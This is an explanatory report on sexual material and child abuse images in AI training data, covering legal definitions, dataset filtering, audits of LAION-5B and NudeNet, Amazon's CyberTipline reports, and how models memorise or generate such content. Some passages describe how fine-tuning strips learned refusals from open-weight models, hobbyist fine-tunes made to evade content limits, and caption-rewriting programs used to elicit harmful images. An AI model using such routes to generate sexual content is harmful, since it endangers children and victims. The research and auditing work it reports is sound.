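# Sexual and Adult Content in AI Training Data: How It Reaches Outputs, How It Is Filtered, and What It Means for Children

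## What counts as sexual content, and how it enters training data

Generative AI models learn to produce text, images and video from very large collections of examples, most of which developers take from the public web. The web holds a great deal of pornography, as well as sex education, medical photographs, love stories, art and, in small amounts, illegal images of child abuse. Crawlers copy all of it in the same way, so some sexual material ends up in a large training dataset unless someone removes it. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about how much to remove, partly because "sexual content" can mean anything from images of child abuse to a leaflet on contraception.

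### The kinds of material and their legal status

Sexual content is a broad category that includes adult content, which is material adults make for other adults, such as pornography and erotic writing. Adult content is legal in most of Europe and North America and illegal in most other parts of the world, according to ECPAT's *Terminology Guidelines* (2025), a reference work from a network of child-protection organisations. Nudity means an unclothed body, whether or not the picture is sexual. Sexual health information covers subjects such as puberty, contraception and infection, and is generally lawful in Europe and North America, though rules for schools vary.

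United States federal law requires producers of pornography to check an identity document for every performer and to keep the records at their business premises. A developer who scrapes the images does not get these records, and often cannot tell from an image alone whether the person in it was at least 18.

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means sexual images or video of a person under 18, and it is illegal to possess in most countries. Many laws still call it "child pornography", a term ECPAT advises against because pornography suggests consenting adults. The U.S. federal statute, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, covers only visual depictions of "sexually explicit conduct", which it defines as a list of sexual acts that includes the "lascivious exhibition" of intimate parts of the body. Nudity alone does not meet that test. ECPAT would also include audio and written stories,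 and its wider term, child sexual exploitation material, also covers pictures that sexualise a child without showing abuse.

AI-generated CSAM is CSAM that a generative model produced or altered. Some of it shows a real child's likeness and some depicts no particular child, and some jurisdictions treat the two differently. In the UK, making, possessing or sharing either is already a crime. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet explains that the law covers any "pseudo-photograph", meaning an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. EU negotiators agreed on an updated directive in June 2026, and its definition clearly covers AI-generated material, even for personal use, according to ECPAT's *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead*. The US statute covers computer images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor. In August 2026, however,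 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possession of such images at home if they depict no particular child, as the advocacy group PACT reported in *Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026).

These differences reflect a moral dispute over whether an image can do serious harm when no child took part in making it. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reject the view that a seeming lack of direct victims makes synthetic material fundamentally different, because it overlooks other risks. ECPAT lists several: the images can victimise children whose likeness appears in them, offenders use them in grooming, and they help sustain a market. They also hinder police work, since investigators may dismiss a photograph of a real victim as synthetic. The point about likeness is the easiest to accept,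 because an identifiable person suffers. ECPAT says more tentatively that viewing such images "may" make offenders more likely to contact children.

### Six hard cases

Suppose a web crawl collects a sex-education page, a breastfeeding photo, a painted nude, a medical image, a romance novel and a forum for gay teenagers. Someone building a dataset could sort them by law and drop only what is a crime to possess, or sort them by moral judgement and drop whatever wrongs or harms somebody. But nobody can check billions of items by hand, so in practice the builder runs an automatic filter. This may be a blocklist, which drops pages containing certain words or web addresses, or a classifier, a model that scores each item so that the builder can remove everything above a threshold. The table gives the likely outcomes, with US federal law on CSAM as the legal standard.

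| Item | Law | Moral judgement | Automatic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-education page | Keep | Keep, with disputes over the right age | Likely drop, for its vocabulary |
| Breastfeeding photo | Keep | Keep, unless someone reposted it for sexual use | Likely drop, for nudity |
| Painted nude | Keep | Keep for adults, with disputes over children | Uncertain |
| Medical image | Keep | Depends on the patient's consent | Likely drop, for nudity |
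| Romance novel | Keep | Keep for adults | Cut in part or drop |
| Forum for gay teenagers | Keep | Keep for its value, or leave out as minors' private talk | Uncertain |

The law column is the same for all six items. A breastfeeding photo or a clinical photograph shows no sexual act and nothing lascivious, and the novel and the forum posts are text, which the statute does not cover. The statute's test for realistic computer images expressly exempts paintings, along with drawings, cartoons and sculptures. A country that bans pornography might well ban the novel. But a builder who removes only CSAM will keep all six items, along with every lawful pornographic site in the crawl.

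Moral judgement often depends on facts that are not in the file. ECPAT gives the example of an ordinary family picture of a young child that someone reposts on a site for people with a sexual interest in children. The repost seriously violates the child's privacy and can make the child a victim of sexual exploitation, but a classifier that looks only at the image cannot tell it from the original because the pixels are the same.

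Automatic filters make mistakes that a human reader would not. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which documents a large open text dataset, describes a filter that scores single sentences and deletes the explicit ones. A romance novel on a web page would lose those sentences and keep the rest, leaving gaps in the story. The paper also acknowledges that existing methods for detecting toxic language discriminate against minority groups, which is a reason to expect filters to misjudge posts on the teenagers' forum even where nothing on it is sexual.

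A filter for images of children has a different problem, because it would also remove legal images that almost nobody would call sexual, such as a portrait of a fully clothed child. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) filters out children rather than "sexually explicit conduct" because such conduct is so hard to define. It counts paintings, digital art and pictures of only part of a child's body as images of children.

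### From web page to dataset

Most large text datasets draw on Common Crawl, an archive that had gathered over 250 billion web pages by early 2024. Companies rarely publish how they process these pages, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released its Dolma dataset and described each step. Although Dolma dates from 2024 and newer pipelines differ in detail, it shows the order in which the steps are done.

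Soldaini and colleagues took 25 snapshots of the crawl and used a small model to predict the language of each page. Keeping only the English pages removed 61.7% of the data. They then deleted paragraphs that recur across many pages, mostly headers and navigation menus, which made up about 70% of all paragraphs. These two steps shrank the collection from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. They next applied quality rules, and the rule against paragraphs that do not end in punctuation alone marked 22.73% of the characters for removal. They filtered for harmful content only after these steps, using two classifiers trained on a public set of toxic online comments, one for hate and one for "NSFW" ("not safe for work", meaning explicit material). They deleted every sentence that scored above a set threshold.

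Most of the text removed from a crawl is removed for reasons unrelated to sex. The early filtering steps catch some pornography by accident. An English-only filter removes a pornographic page in Portuguese, and the punctuation rule probably removes a page of video thumbnails with three-word titles. A well-punctuated erotic story in English passes all these steps, so whether it stays in the data depends on the one classifier at the end. The quality rules aren't neutral either. Soldaini and colleagues call the criteria "inherently ideological", because somebody has to decide which writing is worth keeping.

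Image datasets pair each picture with words that describe it. The words usually come from alt text, the short description that a web author attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. LAION's *FAQ* explains how the German non-profit built its datasets, including LAION-5B, which became one of the best known of this kind. LAION took image addresses and alt text from Common Crawl, downloaded the pictures, and used a model called CLIP to score how well each picture matched its text. It then discarded the pictures. LAION publishes a list of the web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from the original sites.

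The CLIP score measures how well a caption matches its image, so a pornographic image with an accurate caption scores well. LAION publishes links rather than images, so it can truthfully say that its datasets contain no disturbing pictures, while adding that the links may lead to some. Anyone who downloads the pictures then has them on their own machine, whether or not they are legal.

Contamination is a convenient word for unwanted sexual material in a training dataset, although elsewhere in machine learning it usually refers to test questions accidentally included in training data.

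### How the models learn from it

A language model learns first by prediction. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Over a text of $T$ tokens the quantity to minimise is

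$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

This is pretraining. Nothing in the formula distinguishes an erotic story from a recipe, and both shift the parameters by the same rule.

Post-training follows pretraining and uses far less data. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its own answers, and train it towards the ones that score well. A chatbot's tendency to decline sexual requests comes mostly from this stage. Post-training changes how the model tends to behave, but usually leaves intact much of what it learned in pretraining. It can also add sexual material, for example when developers train on real conversations with users or deliberately include explicit requests to teach the model how to respond.

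To train a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, software adds random noise to pictures from a dataset and trains a network to remove it, using each picture's caption as a guide. After enough training, the network can turn pure noise into a new picture. Creţu and colleagues write this as $x = M(p, z)$, where $p$ is the user's prompt, $z$ the starting noise and $x$ the image. The same prompt with different noise gives a different picture, so one harmless result proves little about what a prompt can produce. Here too, developers often then train the network further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of images.

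In the design that Creţu and colleagues studied, the generator has three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, an autoencoder that compresses and restores images, and the denoising network between them. Training all three is expensive, so developers usually train only the denoising network and use ready-made versions of the other two. A developer who carefully filters the captioned pictures still inherits whatever the ready-made parts learned from their own training data.

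### Open and closed weights

A model's parameters are also called its weights. A closed-weight model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it prompts and receive outputs. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and change. Much of what can go wrong later depends on whether the weights are open or closed, because the safeguards sit in different places and some are easy to remove.

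Filters that check prompts and outputs sit outside the model. A developer can keep them running on its own service, but a person who downloads the model can run it without them. Refusals learned in post-training are stored in the model's weights, but fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of new examples, can weaken or remove them. Filtering the original dataset is harder to undo because the user has to supply what the model never learned, though fine-tuning can do that too. A developer can also correct a closed model after release, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Some developers, including OpenAI, have sold fine-tuning of closed models as a service, but the developer still decides what training to allow.

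Creţu and colleagues put the difference into an inequality. Let $t_1$ be the time it takes to adapt a model, $t_2$ the time to generate and check one image, and $Q$ the number of tries before a misuser succeeds with some chosen probability. A defence is good enough if

$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q \geq t_{\max},$$

where the developer sets $t_{\max}$ to something very long, such as twenty years. If a single try succeeds with probability $r$, then the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is $1-(1-r)^n$. An output that turns up once in a thousand tries will, with 90% probability, turn up within about 2,300. That is not many when each one takes seconds, so making an output rare does not protect much by itself. For a closed model the developer's task is to make $Q$ enormous, and it can also suspend an account that keeps trying. With an open model the developer has no such control,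 and the hope has to rest on $t_1$: adapting the model should cost about as much effort as training a new one from scratch.

### Data, model and child

The data a model is trained on, the content it can produce and the content a child sees can change separately, but people tend to conflate them in public debate.

An abuse image in a dataset wrongs the person in it whether or not any model ever produces something similar, because each download makes another copy. Removing the image ends that wrong in the cleaned dataset, but it may do little to change a model's outputs, since a model can combine things it learned separately (concept composition). Leakage, which occurs when sexual content a model learned from its training data appears in its outputs, can therefore be measured only by testing the model. Leakage can also fall without any change to the data, for instance when a developer adds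 an output filter or trains the model to refuse more often.

What a child sees also depends on the product. One app might check users' ages while another offers the same model to anyone. When a company adds an adult mode, it immediately changes what its users can get, even though the dataset and possibly the weights stay the same. A chatbot that searches the web can also show a thirteen-year-old a pornographic page that was never in its training data.

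## What audits have found in image and text datasets

Web-scale image datasets are too large to check by eye. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, calculated that a full-time worker would need 781 years to look at every picture in LAION-5B for one second each. The law also generally bars auditors from searching for CSAM or opening the files. Auditors have therefore relied mostly on fingerprints, automatic scores and word counts, each of which misses some material.

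The first audits of LAION's data looked at legal pornography. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, and found that ordinary words connected with women often returned pornographic pictures. In a second audit, in 2023, Birhane and colleagues found that the rate of hateful captions was about 12% higher in a two-billion-image successor than in LAION-400M. Google's developers, who had trained the image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M, also audited the dataset and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, according to IT World Canada.

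LAION's leaders knew by 2021 that their crawl might have picked up CSAM, according to public chats cited in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. But nobody measured how much CSAM the dataset contained until late 2023.

### The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

An outside party told the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology, about suspicious content in LAION-5B after failing to get anyone else to act. The first sample produced no matches, but it led David Thiel, then the group's chief technologist, to work out a better way of searching. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined several methods, which Thiel explained step by step to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

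Thiel sent links from LAION's dataset to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture, computes a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known CSAM. His team never downloaded or viewed the pictures. The service accepts five queries a second by default, so checking all 5.8 billion links would have taken about 37 years. To narrow the search, Thiel used LAION's stored estimates of how likely each picture was to be explicit and started with the links that scored high.

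The matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that is legally allowed to examine such material. Its staff removed false matches and noted where they could not judge a person's age. LAION-5B came with a numerical summary of each image, and images on similar themes have similar summaries. Thiel then searched for images whose summaries were close to those of the confirmed items, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA.

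Both steps could find only abuse images already on the lists of known material. To look for others, Thiel used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and passed its highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre. Finally, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, gave him access to a database of exact fingerprints, which he compared with those already in LAION's files.

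The audit found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 may or may not be CSAM, because the outside organisations could confirm matches only among items they were able to examine. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* lists mainstream social networks and popular pornographic video sites among the sources. Many of these platforms scan for known CSAM, but usually only when somebody uploads a file. Thiel suspects that much of the material was uploaded before the platforms began scanning, or before child-protection groups added it to their lists.

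IT World Canada reports that Thiel called his count a "significant undercount" for four reasons: the lists of known material are incomplete, many links had gone dead, he did not have access to LAION's original copies of the images, and the explicitness scores that guided the search were not very accurate. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked. If abuse images disappear at the same rate as other images, correcting for dead links alone gives a total $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$ times the number found. Hosts presumably remove abuse images faster than other images, which would raise the total further. Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was two to five times what he had found. That range is an informed guess and should be given less weight than the count.

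The audit also found many intimate pictures, such as nude selfies, of people who had probably never agreed to their publication. Some of these may also be CSAM, since the person's age is often unclear.

It is less certain how much of this material reached a finished model. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Thiel says the first Stable Diffusion models learned from a broad cross-section of the dataset, including pictures that LAION's classifier had scored as explicit. Both statements could be true if the filter let some explicit images through. Going beyond cleaning the dataset, Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download.

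### What Re-LAION-5B removed

LAION withdrew its datasets as the findings became public. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg reporter one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair, since people kept downloading the dataset during that time.

Deleting only the few thousand illegal links from LAION-5B would have revealed them, because public datasets of this kind keep a record of every change. In August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, which hides the illegal links among tens of millions of other deleted entries, nearly all of them harmless or at least legal. One edition drops about 65 million entries, using high explicitness scores together with suspicious keywords. A stricter edition drops about 176 million, or 3% of the dataset, to remove most pornography as well.

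To find the illegal links, LAION used 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, along with 3,114 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million, without opening any of them. These included the 1,008 from the Stanford audit. LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to CSAM known to its partners, because many of the links are probably dead. Based on that number, it also rejects claims that the dataset held many thousands.

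The first statement is reasonable but narrow, and the second goes too far. LAION matched exact fingerprints, which change if someone resizes or crops the picture. LAION's breakdown also shows that the big lists were incomplete. The Canadian list matched 1,129 links and the British list 18, while Thiel's far shorter list matched 1,714. So at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links, nearly half, matched only Thiel's list. Without his audit, LAION could have checked its data against 16.2 million fingerprints and still left those links in.

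The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how much all of them missed. The matches add up to 2,861 but involve only 2,236 different links, so about 625 matches are duplicates, nearly all of them presumably links that appear both on Thiel's list and on one of the others. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in this way, from the overlap between two catches. If the two sets of matches were independent samples, the total would be about

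$$\frac{1{,}147 \times 1{,}714}{625} \approx 3{,}100.$$

The lists are not independent, because widely shared images tend to end up on all of them, and this makes the estimate too low. Any harmless pictures among the images Thiel suspected but did not confirm would make it too high. A total of a few thousand still looks more plausible than LAION's ceiling, though that total leaves out images that no organisation had ever seen.

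"Cleaned of known links" therefore covers only links to files identical to those these organisations knew about in July 2024. It does not cover material discovered since then, or copies of the old dataset that people had already downloaded. LAION urged those people to switch to the new version but cannot make them do so.

### Abuse images in a dataset for nudity detectors

NudeNet is a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train classifiers to detect nudity. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that it contained nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the centre could identify or already knew of.

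That is roughly one image in a thousand, about 2,500 times the rate at which LAION found links to remove. The comparison is loose, because the centre's staff also reviewed images by hand and counted a wider class of harmful material. Still, a higher rate is to be expected, because building a nudity detector requires collecting nude pictures. Some of these came from pornographic sites and social media, and such a collection concentrates whatever illegal material those sites hold. The centre searched only for material it already knew of, so this too is an undercount.

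The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. It examined 50 of them more closely and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. Researchers who used the images may have had CSAM on their machines for years. The classifier could be used without downloading the images.

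### Amazon's million reports

US companies must report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC runs. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the tipline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 2025 reports. The headline said AI-generated abuse images were "flooding the internet", and for six months journalists and a Senate press release made similar claims.

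NCMEC's statistics on AI-related reports supported almost none of the conclusions drawn from them. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the mistake to the tipline's reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". A company might tick it because a user made an abuse image with AI, a user typed a request for one, or the company found an old abuse photograph of a real child in its training data. NCMEC cannot tell these cases apart unless the company adds an explanation.

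In January 2026 a Bloomberg investigation, published in full in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, explained Amazon's "generative AI" reports. Amazon had been scanning data for its AI models, nearly all of it from outside sources, against a database of known CSAM. It removed every match before training and reported it. None of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of all "generative AI" reports in that half-year therefore had nothing to do with AI-generated CSAM.

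Pfefferkorn's letter mistakenly, though understandably at the time, treats all 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as known CSAM. Amazon had told Bloomberg that it deliberately set its matching to be loose and got "a high percentage of false positives", which Pfefferkorn addressed in a postscript the next day. Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 training-data reports from 2025. It confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the other 99.60% as false positives. Amazon has not published a separate figure for the first half of the year, but if the same share held then, the 380,000 reports contained about 1,500 items of actual CSAM.

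Even a fairly accurate tool can produce a false positive share of 99.60% when the material it looks for is rare. Amazon says it scanned billions of items, so it wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand. Confirmed CSAM made up at most about two in a million, so false positives far outnumbered it.

NCMEC mainly complained about what the reports left out. Fallon McNulty, who heads the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon gave almost no information on where the material came from, so "there's nothing then that can be done". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file or its fingerprint. The centre also said it had learned of the false positives only a week earlier. In March 2026 it told Congress that none of the 1.1 million reports had been actionable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

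Amazon responded that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that the reports would lack the detail needed for an investigation because the data came from third parties. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it chose a separate channel so that these reports would not dilute its others. It also said it knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM.

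Loose matching is a sensible way to clean training data. Amazon lost about a million harmless items out of billions, which probably did its models no harm. Reporting every match without human review is much harder to defend, because it left the sorting to a non-profit that also handles cases of children in immediate danger. Amazon's later statements also weaken its claim that it had no better information. In January it said it did not have the data for an actionable report, but in April Amazon (2026) told the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, that it had identified web addresses for the confirmed items "where available" and provided them. By August it was reviewing matches before reporting them and including source addresses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

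Pfefferkorn concluded from the affair that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that reports of it were few. McNulty had said that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave a full-year breakdown for 2025 that appears to conflict with this.

| AI-linked reports to the tipline in 2025 | Number |
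|---|---|
| Amazon's training-data matches | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
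| Role of AI unclear | over 133,000 |

The three rows on users who generated, possessed, altered or tried to make such images come to more than 182,000 reports, nearly three times the total for all AI-related reports in 2024. This increase is far smaller than the headlines suggested, and it is mixed up with changes in how companies report. NCMEC's staff have also labelled more than 158,000 images and videos received since 2023 as AI-generated, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Companies flagged only about 11,000 over the same period, although the reporting form has had a checkbox for this since October 2023. They left AI-generated files unmarked and also ticked the box for real photographs.

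Other companies submitted 12,000 training-data reports, which an NCMEC official had described in January as "a handful". If those companies checked their reports more carefully than Amazon did, the 12,000 may contain more real CSAM than Amazon's million.

### Measurements of text

There are fewer audits of text datasets than of image datasets, and they are mostly about adult content. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1% of the Common Crawl files from late 2020 and kept 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. They then counted words and phrases from a list they had drawn from pornographic sites. At least one appeared on 2.36% of pages, three or more on 1.36%, and ten or more on 0.73%.

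The cut-off matters a lot because a page with one such term might be a news report or a leaflet on contraception, while a page with ten is probably pornography. Luccioni and Viviano had no second method to compare with their word list, so they could not say how often it was wrong. The list would also miss erotic writing that uses other words.

Luccioni and Viviano also tested whether a common quality filter removes this material. The filter uses a small language model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, and measures how badly it predicts each page. The usual measure is perplexity, $e^{L/T}$, where $L$ is the quantity that pretraining minimises and $T$ is the number of tokens on the page. Pages that resemble the good text have low perplexity. When the pages were divided into three equal groups by perplexity, only 0.08% of those in the lowest-perplexity group had ten or more sexual terms,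 against 1.98% in the highest. But the share with at least one term fell only from 2.36% overall to 1.81% in the lowest-perplexity group. The filter therefore removed most of the pages packed with sexual terms and kept most of those that mention sex in passing. This is roughly what many developers would want, although the filter wasn't designed for it.

These figures describe one crawl from 2020, before most of today's filtering, so they don't show what current models are trained on.

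A model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which it splits text, is a newer and indirect source of evidence. Developers usually build this list by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs together most often in a large sample of text. A long phrase gets its own token only if it occurs very often in that sample. Some companies publish the vocabulary but keep the data secret, so outsiders can search the vocabulary for signs of what the sample contained.

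Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and found that more than 23% of its Chinese tokens longer than two characters referred to pornography or online gambling. The most likely source is spam, which repeats the same advertising phrases across huge numbers of pages.

The 23% figure is a share of vocabulary entries, not of the Chinese training text, and a phrase needs only to be frequent enough to become an entry. A developer can also build the vocabulary from one sample of text and train the model on another, better filtered one. The tokens do show that even a leading company had poorly filtered the Chinese text in the sample it used to build the vocabulary, a problem that an audit of English pages alone would have missed.

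### Data that outsiders cannot inspect

Lawsuits may also reveal what is in training data, because a court can order a company to hand over records. In 2025 two producers of pornographic films, Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media, sued Meta, alleging that it had downloaded their films through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to train AI models. The case concerns 2,973 films and could be worth up to $446 million, or $150,000 a film, according to Van der Sar's *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific ‘John Doe’ Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive*. In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, finding that the allegations were enough to infer a "coordinated effort" to gather data, as Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training* reported. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, make a plausible claim, so the ruling does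 not establish what Meta trained on.

The evidence the two sides have since exchanged is thin so far. Van der Sar's *Meta Employees ‘Interacted’ With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows* reports that Meta's own search found several employees who appear to have viewed or opened the producers' films. Meta says this was unauthorised and unrelated to AI training, and that it has found no evidence that anyone downloaded the films on its behalf. It also says that most of the internet addresses in the complaint belong to third parties, and that most of its own addresses on the list belonged to a public service it closed in 2019. The producers want to link the case to a separate suit against a former Meta executive, who they say downloaded nearly 20,000 files at home for work. Meta says he had already left the company by then. As of early November 2026, no court had found that Meta trained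 a model on pornography.

Even a court order does not always produce a full list of training data. In September 2026, in a copyright case over magazines, Meta disclosed that it had trained on nine issues spanning 17 years. The judge said this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Most of what is known about CSAM in training data comes from LAION, which published its links and took the blame for their contents. LAION points out that the developers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral do not disclose their datasets or how they assembled them. Thiel told Hendrix he suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and that he could examine Stable Diffusion only because its makers had been open about their data. He worried that people would blame that openness for the problem.

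The public knows only what companies choose to disclose about closed datasets. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and have reported possible CSAM from it. Meta said it scans too, but didn't say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it scans and has had nothing to report. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports nothing has cleaner data or a less sensitive scanner.

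## How sexual training material reaches a model's outputs

Sexual content gets from a model's training data to its output in four ways. The model can reproduce a particular picture or passage almost exactly. It can generate new content of a kind it has learned when a user asks for it. It can combine things it learned separately into something that was never in the data. And it can add sexual content to a result when nobody asked for any.

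Each of these needs a different remedy. Removing duplicates from a dataset makes copying less likely but does little about the rest. Deleting every illegal image doesn't stop a model from combining legal ones. A model that refuses all sexual requests may still sexualise a woman in a portrait for a company website, because the request wasn't sexual.

### Near-copies of training items

Researchers call a training item memorised when a model can reproduce it nearly exactly. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), an early study of image generators, counts a picture as memorised if a suitable prompt can make the model generate a near-copy.

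Repetition is the main known reason that models memorise particular pictures. Training minimises the average error over the whole dataset, so an item that appears $k$ times among $N$ has a weight of $k/N$ in that average. An image generator is far smaller than its training set and cannot store most of the pictures in it. Storing the details of a picture that appears once among two billion would barely reduce the average error, but storing one that appears thousands of times with the same caption would reduce it far more.

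The 2023 study relied on this to find copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers first found groups of near-identical training pictures by comparing CLIP's numerical summaries of them, since a search for files that match bit for bit would have missed many. They then used the captions of the repeated pictures as prompts and checked the results for copies. They concentrated on repeated pictures because these were orders of magnitude more likely to be memorised. This was an efficient way to show that copying happens, but it makes their success rate a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would receive a copy.

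Removing duplicates before training does not always stop a model from copying its training images. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) found copies in the outputs of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and another generator whose developers had already removed duplicates. Many of the copied pictures came from groups of images that differed only in small, fixed areas. A shop that sells a phone case in fifty patterns may post fifty photographs that are identical except for the pattern. A duplicate-detection tool may keep all fifty, and the model then learns their common layout as if one picture had appeared fifty times. The study also found that copied patches sometimes appeared in a different part of the picture, where its automatic check for copies missed them.

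Both studies tested generators that are now several years old, so they explain the mechanism better than they describe current products. Language models also memorise a passage more easily when it is repeated often, according to earlier work cited in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024). Deleting repeated paragraphs, as Dolma's builders did to remove navigation menus, should therefore also reduce copying.

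A model is most likely to copy sexual material that many sites have reposted, such as promotional pictures for pornographic films or a leaked intimate photo that spread widely. For the person in a leaked photo, a near-copy is worse than a new picture of an imaginary body because it shows strangers the same image again. Abuse images that offenders have traded for years may also recur in a web crawl, in slightly different versions that an exact fingerprint would miss.

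### Sexual content on request

A model can produce pornography without copying its training pictures. If many of those pictures share a word in their captions, the model learns what they have in common and can generate new examples.

*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* measured how readily unmodified Stable Diffusion produces sexual images. The 2025 study generated about 16,000 images from a public collection of prompts tagged as sexual, violent or harassing, and ran a nudity detector over them. The sexual-content rate across all the prompts was 15.93%. The detector found nudity in 24.74% of the images from prompts tagged "sexual". It probably missed some nudity in the rest, and some prompts with that tag may not have called for any.

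A more recent study, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), used a program that rewrites ordinary news captions into prompts for harmful images. It tested five open image generators, some with built-in safety mechanisms and some that hobbyists had fine-tuned to get around content restrictions. All five readily produced violent and stereotyped pictures, and the hobbyist versions were especially prone to producing sexually explicit ones. This suggests that the original developers had limited sexual output more than violence, and that fine-tuning undid some of that work. The original web scrape may not explain everything a hobbyist version produces, because whoever fine-tuned it also chose new training pictures.

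### How many examples a concept takes

Developers want to know how much of something they can leave in a dataset before a model learns to produce it. Verma and colleagues looked for an "imitation threshold", the smallest number of training images after which a model can make new, recognisable pictures of a given person's face or in a given artist's style. Imitation differs from memorisation because the new picture need not resemble any single training image.

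The direct way to find the threshold would be to train many models that differ only in how many pictures of one person are in their training data. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single person or style with 100,000 available images. They used a cheaper method, which compares people who already appear in the data different numbers of times.

Verma and colleagues took 400 names or styles for each of four groups and counted the training images of each. They checked the images with recognition software because only about 60% of those whose caption named a person or style actually showed it. They then generated 1,000 pictures for each name and measured how closely these resembled the real ones. The resemblance was close to zero for people with few training images and rose sharply beyond a certain number, which they took as the threshold.

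| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The measurements agree fairly well with human judgement. Fifteen people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their ratings put 82.5% of the celebrities on the same side of the threshold as the software did.

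Pictures of a person do not all teach the model equally, although the method assumes they do. One celebrity had 706 training pictures but appeared alone in only six, and the model imitated her badly. Politicians have about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may explain their lower threshold. The count can also miss pictures when a name has more than one spelling. One actor seemed to have only 172 pictures, well below the threshold, yet the model imitated her well. The researchers then counted a second spelling of her name and found 12,349 pictures in all. A developer who removes a person's pictures by searching for one name could miss some in the same way.

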